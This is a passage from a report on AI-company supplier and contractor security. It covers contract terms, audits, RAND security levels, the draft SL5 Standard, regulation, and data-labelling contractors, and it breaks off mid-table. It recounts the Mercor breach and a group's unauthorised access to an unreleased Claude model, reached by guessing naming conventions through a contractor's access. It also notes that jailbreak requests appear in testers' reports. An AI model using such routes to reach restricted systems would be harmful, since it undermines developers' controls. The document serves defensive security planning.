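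A supplier should stay in the inventory after its contract ends, until it has confirmed that it deleted the company's files and the company has closed the supplier's accounts. A law firm that finished its work two years ago may still have the whole file, and a former data contractor may still have every instruction the company sent it. Contracts can require suppliers to confirm the deletion and to give prompt notice if they are sold or hire a new subcontractor, so the company doesn't have to learn of these changes from the news.

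## Contract terms, audits and security standards for suppliers

An AI company influences how a supplier handles its information mainly through the contract, but suing over a leak rarely helps. The company would have to prove which of several suppliers the leak came from. Contracts also tend to cap what the supplier has to pay, and compensation can't make a leaked launch date secret again. The terms most worth negotiating are those that require the supplier to help prevent a leak or that help the company learn of one sooner.

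In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied how to protect the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. They recommend secrecy agreements for staff even at the lowest level of protection, but as "a complement to, not a replacement for, technical controls". Their list of 44 ways to steal such knowledge includes a "front" supplier set up by an intelligence service. Such a supplier would sign any contract, so an AI company has to check who owns a firm before negotiating with it.

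### Limits on what suppliers use and keep

A use limit allows the supplier to use the company's information only for the job in the contract. For example, a translation agency may not train its own software on the company's documents, and a public-relations firm may not describe the company's launch when it pitches to another client. Use limits usually fail because of vague exceptions. A supplier's standard terms may let it use customer data "to improve the service", which could cover almost anything. Staff may also paste a document into an AI service without thinking of that as a use. The contract should therefore explicitly ban using the company's information to improve the supplier's service and pasting it into AI services.

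A retention limit sets a date by which the supplier must delete the information, such as 30 days after the work ends. Training methods need the most protection in the first months, because they lose value as better ones appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, a method two years behind the best needs eight times the computing power, so a thief gains much less from it. Floor plans do not lose value in this way, so they need a firm deletion date even more.

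Retention limits fail when the law or professional rules require a supplier to keep records, as they often do for law firms and accountants. Backups may also hold copies for months after staff have deleted the originals. A contract can name the records the supplier may keep and require it to encrypt them.

Proof of deletion is usually a certificate in which a manager at the supplier declares that the files are gone. Requiring one has some value because it makes someone check, particularly if the certificate must list each system, backup and sub-supplier. But it can't prove that no copy survives on an old laptop. A stronger method is to give the supplier only encrypted files and withdraw the key when the work ends, though this also fails if someone saved a decrypted copy.

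### Limits on who sees the information

Some suppliers work for several AI developers. Separation terms require them to store each customer's files separately, with different passwords and encryption keys, and sometimes to use different staff, so that one stolen password exposes only one customer. But the same administrators and backup system often serve every customer, and an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can get from one customer's files to another's, as APT10 allegedly did at managed service providers. Separate staff also don't help if one manager supervises both teams and remembers what each is doing.

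Under a named-staff term, the supplier lists everyone who may see the information, asks the company before adding anyone, and reports departures the same day so that the company can close accounts. The list tends to leave out the supplier's own IT staff, who may be able to read everything. It also can't reveal a false identity, such as that of a North Korean worker hired under another name. A foreign service could use the list to choose whom to recruit, so few people should have a copy.

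A contract term requiring approval of sub-suppliers lets the AI company refuse one before the supplier sends it any of the company's files, for instance because the sub-supplier stores data in a country whose government might demand it. Large hosted services rarely accept a veto. They tend to publish a list of sub-suppliers and give customers some weeks to object, and a customer that objects may have no remedy except to stop using the service.

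The other term is *flow-down*, which requires the supplier to put the same security duties into its contracts with sub-suppliers. Without it, a staffing agency could promise strict secrecy and then store confidential information with a firm that has made no such promise. Flow-down is hard to enforce because the AI company may have no right to sue the sub-supplier or even to see its contract. Duties can also weaken at each step, as when the supplier's contract requires "encryption" but the sub-supplier's requires only "reasonable measures".

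Reporting deadlines also add up along the chain. Suppose each firm has 72 hours to report a breach to its own customer, and the breach happens at a firm three contracts away from Halden, the fictional AI company from the previous section. If every firm uses the full time, Halden learns of the breach after nine days, even though no one has broken a contract. A flow-down term can avoid this delay by requiring sub-suppliers to tell Halden directly, provided they know whose files they hold.

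### Audits, breach notices and government demands

Audit rights let a company inspect a supplier's premises, records and logs instead of relying on the supplier's word. Many companies that have this right never use it, because audits are expensive and awkward. Suppliers with many customers often refuse inspections and offer an outside auditor's report instead, out of a reasonable concern that one customer's auditor might see another customer's data. Companies can more easily get a narrower right to see the logs for their own files at any time and to carry out a full inspection after a breach, and this may be more useful.

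A breach-notice term gives the supplier a fixed number of hours, often 24 or 72, to report a leak. Without one, the supplier could spend weeks on its own investigation while the company keeps sending new files to a compromised mailbox. The event that starts the clock matters more than the number of hours. If the clock starts when the supplier has "confirmed" a breach, its lawyers can postpone confirmation. Some terms cover only personal data, so the supplier wouldn't have to report the theft of a floor plan. The contract should cover everything the company sent and start the clock at the first reasonable suspicion. Even then, a supplier can't report an intruder it hasn't noticed. In the BRICKSTORM cases, a company with a 24-hour term would typically still have learned of the breach more than a year after it began.

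Contract terms on government demands require a supplier to tell the company before handing anything over, to challenge demands it considers unlawful, and to release as little as possible. These terms work against an ordinary court order but fail when the law forbids the supplier to disclose the demand. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work and keep what they know about it secret, and American authorities can attach secrecy orders to some demands. A contract cannot override such laws, so it is more reliable to keep files out of the country concerned, or to store them there only in encrypted form with the key kept elsewhere.

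The company's bargaining power also varies by supplier. A chip maker with a two-year waiting list can refuse any term it dislikes, while an eight-person firm may agree to everything and carry out very little. Contracts probably help most with suppliers in between, which want the business and have the staff to meet the terms.

### Checking whether a supplier keeps its promises

An AI company can choose among several forms of evidence.

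| Evidence | What it examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier's own account of its security | Whatever the supplier doesn't know or won't admit |
| Outside security rating | Systems visible from the internet, such as servers that lack updates | Everything behind a login |
| SOC 2 report | Whether the supplier's stated controls exist (Type 1) or worked over a period of months (Type 2), in an independent accountant's opinion | Systems outside the scope, often including the supplier's hosting company |
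| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the supplier has an organised way of managing security risks | How well any one defence resists attack |
| Penetration test | Whether hired hackers can break into agreed systems in an agreed time | Methods the testers may not use, such as bribery |
| On-site audit | Premises, records and habits during the visit | The rest of the year |

Contract terms, audits and security standards are worth having because each can expose a careless supplier. The scope of a certificate matters more than having one. An ISO 27001 certificate may cover a supplier's head office but not the branch that works for the AI company. A SOC 2 report may also list controls that the customer is supposed to operate, such as removing the accounts of people who have left, and the auditor's conclusion assumes that the customer operates them.

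Audits and penetration tests don't show that a supplier would withstand a state. Auditors check samples against a list of known good practices, but a capable intelligence service can use a flaw that nobody else knows about, or recruit an employee with authorized access. States can also put in far more effort than testers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the most serious state operations as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Four penetration testers working for two weeks put in about 320 hours, which 1,000 people match in roughly 20 minutes. Few suppliers will ever face an operation of that size, but a clean test result is weak evidence that a supplier would withstand even a much smaller one.

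Audit evidence also goes out of date, and companies usually pay for their own audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss both problems for AI developers, but their reasoning applies equally well to suppliers. They warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible even for AI developers.

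A company with a limited budget could make its tests more specific. Most penetration tests check whether someone can get into the supplier's network. Halden could instead pay testers to find a harmless file it has placed among its own documents at the supplier, then ask the supplier when it noticed the testers. Halden would learn more about its own exposure from this than from a general certificate, though the supplier has to agree to the test.

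### Guidance and security levels

Australia's signals directorate published joint guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026. Seven agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States support it. The guidance divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. For third-party services, the agencies suggest contract terms that restrict the supplier's use of customer data for training, grant audit rights, keep the customer's data in a separate cloud location, and set out who is responsible for what.

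The six components help a company check that it has looked beyond software. But most of the guidance deals with tampering, such as poisoned training data or malicious code inside a model file. Much less of it covers spies who steal information without changing anything. The guidance is also voluntary, and suppliers such as law firms and builders do not fit well into any of the six components.

Audits don't specify which attackers a system should be able to stop. A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights addresses this with a scale of *Security Levels*.

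| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's wording is weaker for SL5, saying only that one "could plausibly" claim that a system at that level would stop such attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. A staffing agency is unlikely to have better security than the AI company it serves, so a company that wants protection from states has to assume that most of its suppliers cannot provide that protection.

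Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the scale from model weights to research knowledge. They include separate secrecy agreements for each compartment of research at level 3, and separate suppliers for the most sensitive compartments at level 5. They warn against using their lists as a compliance checklist, because a supplier could meet every item for level 3 and still leave a gap that a criminal group would find.

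### The supplier controls in the draft SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues have begun to turn SL5, the top level of the scale, into requirements. They published version 0.1 in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI developers. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It builds on NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so each control has a NIST code. Six of the controls directly concern suppliers.

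SA-4 covers the terms a buyer writes into a purchase contract: the security functions a product must have, the evidence that they work, protection for security documents, and the conditions for accepting delivery. The draft applies it mainly to AI chips. Buyers should require features such as memory that the host computer cannot read, and attestation, which is cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and of the code it runs. Chip makers have to include these features before they finalise the design, so buyers must ask early. But asking for a feature in a future chip reveals something about the buyer's plans. Several developers could ask together to hide whose plan it was.

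SA-21 requires screening of outside developers who build critical systems. NIST explains that this includes listing everyone authorised to work on the system, and may include reviewing the firm's owners. The draft assigns these developers to the same five sensitivity levels as the AI company's own staff (the next section describes the screening). It acknowledges that private background checks are inherently limited and that companies may need government help. SA-21 was written for system developers, so a company would have to extend it to lawyers and recruiters itself.

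SR-3(1) calls for several sources of critical components, which conflicts with secrecy because each source learns something about the buyer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose using separate suppliers for separate compartments, which would partly resolve the conflict. Halden could buy its research machines from one manufacturer and the machines that serve its customers from another. Neither manufacturer would see the whole expansion, but Halden would lose some of its volume discount and have no backup supplier for either kind of machine.

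SR-3(3), the flow-down rule, requires the controls in a supplier's contract to appear in its subcontractors' contracts too. The draft adds checks on fourth and fifth parties. The rule applies to "relevant" subcontractors, and the company has to decide which those are.

SR-5(2) requires an assessment before the company selects, accepts, modifies or updates a product or service. The draft's addition covers tests on a sample of newly delivered AI chips, which a later section discusses. For hosted services, the most useful part is the requirement to assess updates. A document service that was acceptable last year may since have added an AI assistant that reads every file and sends text to another firm, without anyone at the customer signing a new contract.

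SR-6 covers regular reviews of suppliers, including foreign ownership and how well they check their own suppliers. NIST also suggests searching public sources for signs of stolen information. The draft calls for "rigorous, continuous assessment of all suppliers" against the same criteria, but sets no interval or pass mark. This would be an enormous task for a company with 600 suppliers, which would more likely just run an automated scan.

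In four of the six controls (SA-21, SR-3(1), SR-3(3) and SR-6), the draft mostly tells companies to apply NIST SP 800-161, the guide to supply chain risk from the previous section. It also relies on that guide for hardware generally, so it shares the guide's emphasis on tampered equipment. The draft aims to protect advanced models, the research and software behind them, and their inputs and outputs. It does not list launch dates or chip orders, so a company could meet all six controls and still fail to stop an events agency from leaking details of its next release.

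The draft is not binding, and its authors expect to change it considerably. One open question is whether a company's certification of its own secure buildings gives any meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. MATS, a research training programme, says on its page *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* that they are preparing the next version and working with NIST and AI developers on voluntary standards.

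### What AI companies promise about suppliers

AI developers' safety policies focus on dangerous abilities and the theft of model weights, and mention suppliers mainly as sources of tampered goods. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic described plans to buy employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers, scan all outside software for known flaws, and hire outside testers to simulate attacks through the software supply chain. It called these descriptions non-binding, and they contain no promise about what a data contractor, builder or law firm may learn or keep.

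In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard it then applied to its more capable models. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, while the previous one had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The change was candid, since few companies could stop such people, but it left out one of the more likely ways for a state to obtain research. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the 2024 plans and the 2025 exclusion can't be assumed to reflect its present position. Anthropic mentions no new duties for suppliers in its summaries of the versions from then until May 2026.

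Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but removes sensitive details about its training methods and the organisations it works with. Outsiders therefore can't use the reports to draw up a list of Anthropic's suppliers, but they also can't use them to judge how well Anthropic supervises those suppliers. Any company that keeps its suppliers secret will have the same difficulty showing that it manages them properly.

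### Binding rules

Governments have written several binding rules that touch on suppliers, but none was designed to keep an AI company's plans secret.

Section 1513 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and then add it to its procurement rules. The framework must cover insider threats, supply chain risks and theft. The act set June 16, 2026 as the date for a progress report to Congress. Contractors have no duties under the section until the department changes its procurement rules.

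The US defence department began putting its contractor certification, known as CMMC, into contracts on November 10, 2025, at first relying mostly on contractors' own assessments. The second phase was scheduled to begin on November 10, 2026. It requires many contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information to have an outside assessor confirm that they meet 110 requirements. Contractors must pass the duty on to subcontractors that handle the same information, an arrangement called flow-down, and CMMC is probably the best working example of it. But CMMC is designed to protect the government's information, so a server maker could be certified for its defence work and keep an AI company's orders on a different, uncertified system.

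California's SB 53 applies to AI developers, not their suppliers. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic has done, though smaller companies are exempt from some of the law's requirements. A leaked chip order is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so the law does not cover most of what suppliers know.

The European Union's NIS2 directive comes closest to regulating suppliers directly. It covers medium and large firms in listed sectors, including electricity, cloud computing, data centres, managed IT services and electronics manufacturing. They must manage the security risks from their own direct suppliers and report significant incidents to the authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. National laws were due by October 17, 2024, but many countries were late, and in May 2025 the European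 Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 members, so a supplier's duties depend on its country. Firms must also tell customers, where appropriate, about significant incidents likely to disrupt their service, but this requirement doesn't cover a spy who copies files without affecting the service.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of hardware and software products. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main duties, such as secure design and security updates, apply from December 11, 2027. The act should eventually make some of the products in suppliers' offices harder to break into, but it doesn't require a staffing agency or law firm to keep a customer's secrets.

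A company that wants to hear about a silent theft of its plans therefore still needs a term in its own contract.

### Can small suppliers afford it?

Critics of strict supplier rules argue that small firms cannot afford to follow them, and the previous section's example supports this. The visa adviser in that example earns $60,000 a year from the AI company. If an outside audit and the preparation for it cost $40,000, the adviser would have to raise its prices sharply, decline the work, or sign the contract without meeting its terms and hope that nobody checks. Signing without complying would be the worst outcome for the AI company, because its records would wrongly show that the supplier was well protected. Strict rules could also push work towards a few large suppliers that each hold many customers' secrets. Lawmakers have accepted some of this argument, and NIS2 exempts most firms with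 fewer than 50 employees. But the adviser, with eight employees, had the highest exposure score of the five suppliers in the example.

The usual answer is to set duties in tiers. If the tiers follow the value of the information and not the size of the contract, they might look like this:

| Supplier | Duties | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data contractor | All the terms above | Yearly outside audit, and a test aimed at the company's own files |
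| Public-relations firm | Named staff, 24-hour notice, deletion after 30 days | SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate |
| Visa adviser | Named staff, 24-hour notice, work only on the company's systems | The company's own logs |
| Caterer | A short secrecy clause | None |

The visa adviser belongs in a high tier but has a low budget, so tiers alone would not help it. The workspace makes its duties affordable. The AI company gives the adviser's staff accounts on a remote desktop that the company runs and monitors, and the files never leave it. The adviser no longer needs its own secure storage, and the company handles deletion and can see who opened what. If the workspace costs $3,000 per person a year, eight people cost $24,000, which is less than the audit and provides more protection.

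A spy who steals an adviser's login to the workspace gets into a system that the AI company runs, so the company must keep the workspace apart from the rest of its network. Software can block copying and screenshots, but it can't stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks and succeeded in 91% of attempts. Some suppliers also can't do their work in a customer's workspace. A law firm has to keep its own records, and a chip maker will not run its factory from a customer's remote desktop.

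Sometimes it is cheaper to send suppliers less information. For example, many researchers' published papers would support a work permit application as well as a description of their current project would.

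## Contractors who label data and test models

Contractors who label data or test models cannot do their work unless the AI company shows them what it is trying to build. The people who grade a model's answers for a data contractor have to know what the developer counts as a good answer. Outside testers need access to the model, often before the public knows it exists.

Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through platforms the company uses to collect human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which covers the risk report Anthropic published in August. They produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each.

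### What task instructions reveal

Developers train a language model on a very large amount of text, then use people's work to shape how it behaves. A contractor's staff may write questions with ideal answers for the model to imitate. They may also pick the better of two answers from the model, and the developer uses thousands of these choices to train a scoring program that rewards the kind of answer people prefer. For longer jobs, such as preparing a company's accounts, experts write the task and either criteria or a small program for marking the result, and the developer trains the model on the task until it scores well.

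| What the contractor sees | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|
| Which experts the developer wants, and how many | Subjects in which the next model should improve |
| Examples of bad answers | Faults in the current model |
| Grading rules | Behaviour that the training rewards |
| Tasks with their marking programs | Part of the training method, in a form that others can reuse |
| Answers from an unreleased model | How good the model already is |

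Suppose Halden, the fictional AI company from earlier sections, hires 200 tax lawyers through a data contractor and tells them to mark answers down more for citing an invented court case than for leaving out a real one. A rival who reads the instruction learns that Halden wants its model to do tax work and that the model still makes up cases. The rival also learns that Halden is trying to fix this through training rather than with a separate program that checks citations, but not whether the training worked.

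That limits the value of such documents. The instructions also don't show the model's size or how much of the data the developer used, so a spy with the instructions for fifty projects may be unable to tell which few mattered.

Testers learn less about how a company trains its models and more about what the models can do. Their reports may list requests that got past a model's safeguards, and an attacker could use those requests until the developer fixes the gaps.

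In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest data contractors, kept working documents for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. The reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents, some marked confidential. The files included instructions for improving Google's chatbot and hundreds of prompts for a project to make xAI's model better at conversation. Others gave contractors' names and private email addresses. The projects had code names, but contractors said they could often work out who the customer was. Scale said it would investigate, and it switched off public sharing.

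This was carelessness, and there is no known attacker. Open links save time when thousands of new workers need the same page, but because they require no login, they leave little record of who used them. Scale's customers could therefore hardly rule out that a foreign intelligence service had read the pages. In the same month, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale, so a competitor would own nearly half of the firm that held Google's and xAI's instructions.

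### The Mercor breach

In the best-documented theft from a data contractor, criminals stole from Mercor, a San Francisco firm founded in 2023. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds Google.

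In late March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP hid code for stealing login details in LiteLLM, a free program that connects other software to AI services (the next section explains how). Mercor, which used the program, confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an older extortion group, then said it had Mercor's data and began to auction it. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, but researchers at the security firm Wiz think the two groups have started working together. None of these accounts links the theft to a state, though a state could have bid in the auction.

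Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data. Court filings and the hackers' statements break this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents from people Mercor had recruited or interviewed. By that count, the interviews and documents made up more than 70% of the material. The breakdown has no category for customers' training data.

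It could still be in the other categories. The samples Lapsus$ published appeared to include internal support tickets and messages from Slack, the workplace chat service, where staff might well discuss a customer's project. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* page also mentions screenshots of contractors' computers. If Mercor's software took those screenshots while people worked, some would show a customer's instructions.

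Meta stopped its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not pause its projects. Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure by April 4. A pause keeps new instructions away from an intruder who may still be in Mercor's systems, but it can't recover instructions already taken. Whether a pause was worth the lost work therefore depended largely on how much each customer trusted Mercor's statement that it had "moved promptly" to contain the breach.

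Contractors began to sue within days. Lisa Gill filed a class action on April 1, alleging that poor security had left more than 40,000 people open to identity theft and fraud. A law firm filed another on April 21, according to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, and the OECD page lists at least seven. The suits concern workers' personal data and how Mercor collected it, so they are unlikely to reveal much about what the AI developers lost. ClaimsHero, a law firm seeking claimants, says Mercor's agreement with its workers requires private arbitration, so some claims may never reach a public court.

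On June 25, about three months after the breach, Mercor (2026) announced that it had finished its investigation with outside forensics experts. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated the same day, confirmed to the experts it recruits that the incident had affected their personal information. The headline of Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* seems to describe a broader exposure, but the article describes personal data, not a client's training methods.

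When Nolan wrote in April, the only reports that the thieves had also taken customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were online and unconfirmed. Public accounts also don't show whether anyone bought the files. The most specific evidence that information about a customer leaked comes from an incident involving Anthropic two weeks after the breach.

### From Mercor to Claude Mythos Preview

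On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A dozen launch partners, including Anthropic, and about 40 other organisations could use it for defence, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.

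The forum was a Discord channel for people who hunt for information about unreleased models. The group said its members were curious and had not used the model for hacking, and nothing in the reporting links them to a state or a criminal group. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and so had legitimate access to some of them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group combined this access with details from the Mercor breach about how Anthropic names its models. Those details helped the group guess where the new model was, and the member's access then worked on it.

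Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, supported by screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use the model, but it can't show where the group learned the naming habits. Jungco reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that the contractor's identity is also unclear.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

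Anthropic's August risk report describes a similar case. After an outside tip in April, the company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The access lasted several weeks, and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of learning of it, and said that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. The two weeks fit Bloomberg's dates, but these may be separate incidents, because Bloomberg's contractor tested models and the contractors in the risk report labelled data. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worried most that someone might have used the key to collect the model's answers and train another model on them.

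Each of the two problems Bloomberg reported would have been minor by itself. Knowing how Anthropic names things is useless without an account, and the contractor had been using its account for ordinary testing. The leak at Mercor made the other supplier's access more dangerous although nothing had changed at that supplier, and a company that ranks its suppliers once a year would have missed the increased risk. After a leak at one supplier, the security team should review every other supplier's access and work out what someone could do with it using the leaked information. Anthropic had about two weeks between the Mercor breach and the announcement to change its names, if it knew they had leaked.

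*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a claim by David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software security firm Contrast Security, that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He gave no evidence for this. The group succeeded only because one member had the right job, which weakens his inference, but an intelligence service can arrange for someone to get such a job.

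### Spies who apply for the job, and experts who sell advice

North Korea places many remote workers in foreign companies, mainly for the wages. On June 30, 2025, the US Justice Department announced two indictments, an arrest, and searches of 29 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. A laptop farm is usually a home where an accomplice keeps the computers that employers send to new staff. The worker connects to the computer from abroad, so the employer sees an American internet address. Prosecutors said the conspirators in one case had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies.

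One of those companies was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Prosecutors said that between January 19 and April 2, 2024, someone overseas accessed the contractor's laptop and files without authorisation and took technical data, some of it marked as subject to US arms export controls. The case suggests that hiring a worker who only wants the salary can still lead to stolen data, though it isn't evidence that North Korea set out to get AI technology.

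Data contractors are an easy target for such applicants because they hire remotely, in large numbers and at short notice. Video interviews offer little protection. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise attacks, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean after four video interviews and a background check. The company noticed when the new employee's laptop began to load malware.

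An intelligence service can also pay experts for advice while they stay in their jobs. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in a US court in July 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence. Yeo had advertised jobs at a fake consulting company and received more than 400 résumés, about 90% of them from American military and government staff with security clearances. Yeo also paid people to write reports, supposedly for clients in Asia. An army officer at the Pentagon received at least $2,000 for a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China.

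China has the same worry about foreigners. In May 2023, its state television showed a raid on Capvision, a firm that arranges paid calls between experts and clients, and accused foreign clients of using such firms to get state secrets.

The published cases mostly concern officials and soldiers, so the risk to people who grade AI answers is an inference. The inference seems fair because many graders are specialists who work by the hour for several firms and also get offers of paid calls from genuine investors. An offer becomes suspicious when the questions move from the grader's profession to a current project, such as this month's grading rules.

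A company can forbid its contractors to consult for anyone else, but it would lose many of the best ones, because a practising surgeon will not give up other income for a few hours of grading. A less restrictive rule lets contractors consult about their profession but never about the project, and requires them to report anyone who asks about it. People report more readily if they won't lose work for it, so the company has to keep paying a grader who admits to having already consulted about the project once, even if it moves that grader to a less sensitive task.

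### Splitting the work and hiding its purpose

Halden could divide its tax project so that no contractor sees all of it. One firm would write the questions and another would grade the answers, while Halden's own staff would write the marking programs and decide how much each criterion counts. A spy at the firm writing the questions would learn that Halden is interested in tax, but not which answers it rewards.

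Splitting a project among contractors makes a partial leak more likely but a complete leak much less likely. If Halden uses four contractors, and each has the 3% yearly chance of leaking used earlier, the chance that at least one leaks in a given year rises from 3% to about 11%. The chance that all four leak in the same year falls to about one in 1.2 million, but only if the leaks are independent. They may not be if the contractors work on the same labelling platform, so Halden should ask whether they do.

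The main drawback of splitting the work is lower quality, because graders who don't know that the answers are for tax professionals may reward simple explanations that professionals don't want. Halden would also have to pay for some of the work twice, manage four contracts and lose part of its volume discount. Splitting is probably worthwhile for the few projects that would reveal most about the next model, and for marking programs in all of them.

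Code names are an easy precaution, but they should carry no meaning. A name like "tax-v3" reveals the subject and shows that there were two earlier versions. Even meaningless names are a problem if they follow a pattern, because an outsider who has seen several can guess the next. Halden should therefore draw the names at random and give each contractor its own. Its staff will sometimes mix them up, and someone will have to keep the list that matches names to projects secret.

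Contractors can still identify a customer from a logo in the corner of a slide, or by asking the model who made it. Halden would need to remove its branding from the task pages and stop the test model from naming its maker. These steps would not help much if the model has a recognisable style, because experienced graders may identify it from the first paragraph.

### Controlling what each account can reach

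The company-run workspace from the previous section also suits contractors, but it would be expensive to give to all of them. At $3,000 per person, remote desktops for 50,000 people would cost $150 million a year. If Halden gave them only to the 300 people who see whole projects or marking programs, it would pay $900,000 a year. Everyone else could use a web page that shows one task at a time and has no download button, so copying a whole project by photographing the screen would take a long time.

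A company that runs its own feedback platform is still at risk. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters against biological weapons for eleven months, and no record was kept of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had another model search the conversations for biological content, and staff who read the ones that still looked suspicious found no clearly concerning misuse. This search would not have picked out someone who spent those months asking ordinary questions to measure how good the models were.

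Each worker needs an individual account. If twenty graders share a login and someone copies 3,000 tasks at night, the company can tell from the log only that one of the twenty did it, and has to lock out all of them to stop the copying. The main drawback of individual accounts is the administrative work, which is considerable when people join and leave every week. Workers can also still lend or rent out their logins, so the company has to watch for signs such as an account that is active twenty hours a day.

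The best defence against what Bloomberg described is to check permission on the server for every request. The server identifies the account, looks up which models that account may use for its current task, and refuses anything else. The model's address can then be public without giving anyone access. Kyars's *Mythos* (2026), a commentary on the case, makes this argument and suggests that the contractor's permission covered the vendor's environment too broadly. The server should also give the same reply whether a model is off limits or doesn't exist, because different replies would let someone guessing names confirm that an unreleased model exists.

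These checks would take engineering time at Halden and cause delays. Somebody has to keep the list of permissions up to date, and when a new test model is missing from it, a hundred testers may sit idle for a morning. Staff under pressure tend to solve this by granting access to everything "for now". Access that expires after a day would get the testers working again without leaving a permanent gap.

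Access should expire at the end of every task unless someone renews it. Short expiry times also make a stolen API key less useful, because a key that expires after 24 hours won't work for someone who buys it a week later. Expiry doesn't help if the thief has found a flaw that keeps producing new keys. It also interrupts people, and a manager who has to approve 400 renewals every Monday will soon approve them without reading them. Renewing access automatically, but only for workers who have a current task, avoids most of the interruptions and manual approvals.

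### Checking who people are

A worker who uses a stolen American identity will pass a background check, because the name and address are real and the criminal record is clean. The company also has to check that the person doing the work is the person in the documents, preferably face to face.

For a contractor with staff in thirty countries, a local notary or partner office could compare each worker's face with their passport and hand over the laptop at the same visit. If this costs $60 per person, checking 50,000 people would cost $3 million. Halden could again limit it to those who see more than single tasks. A live video check is cheaper but weaker, as KnowBe4's four interviews suggest. The company should repeat either check from time to time without notice, because one person may pass it and another do the work.

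Identity checks also produce data worth stealing. The three terabytes of interviews and identity documents allegedly stolen from Mercor would help anyone who wants to impersonate a real doctor or engineer at another data contractor. A contractor can reduce this risk by keeping the result of each check and deleting the passport scan and the recording, but it then has less evidence to show an auditor or a court if someone disputes the check.

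Most AI companies leave the screening of these workers to the contractor. Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that screening at many of its vendors would not have stopped even the less capable of the weapon-makers it plans for, and that before April 2026 such a person could probably have been hired by one of them. An intelligence service would have had less trouble getting someone hired, because it can produce better false papers.

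### Five levels of sensitivity

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much harm the person in it could do with their access to protected models and critical infrastructure.

| Level | Main checks and duties |
|---|---|
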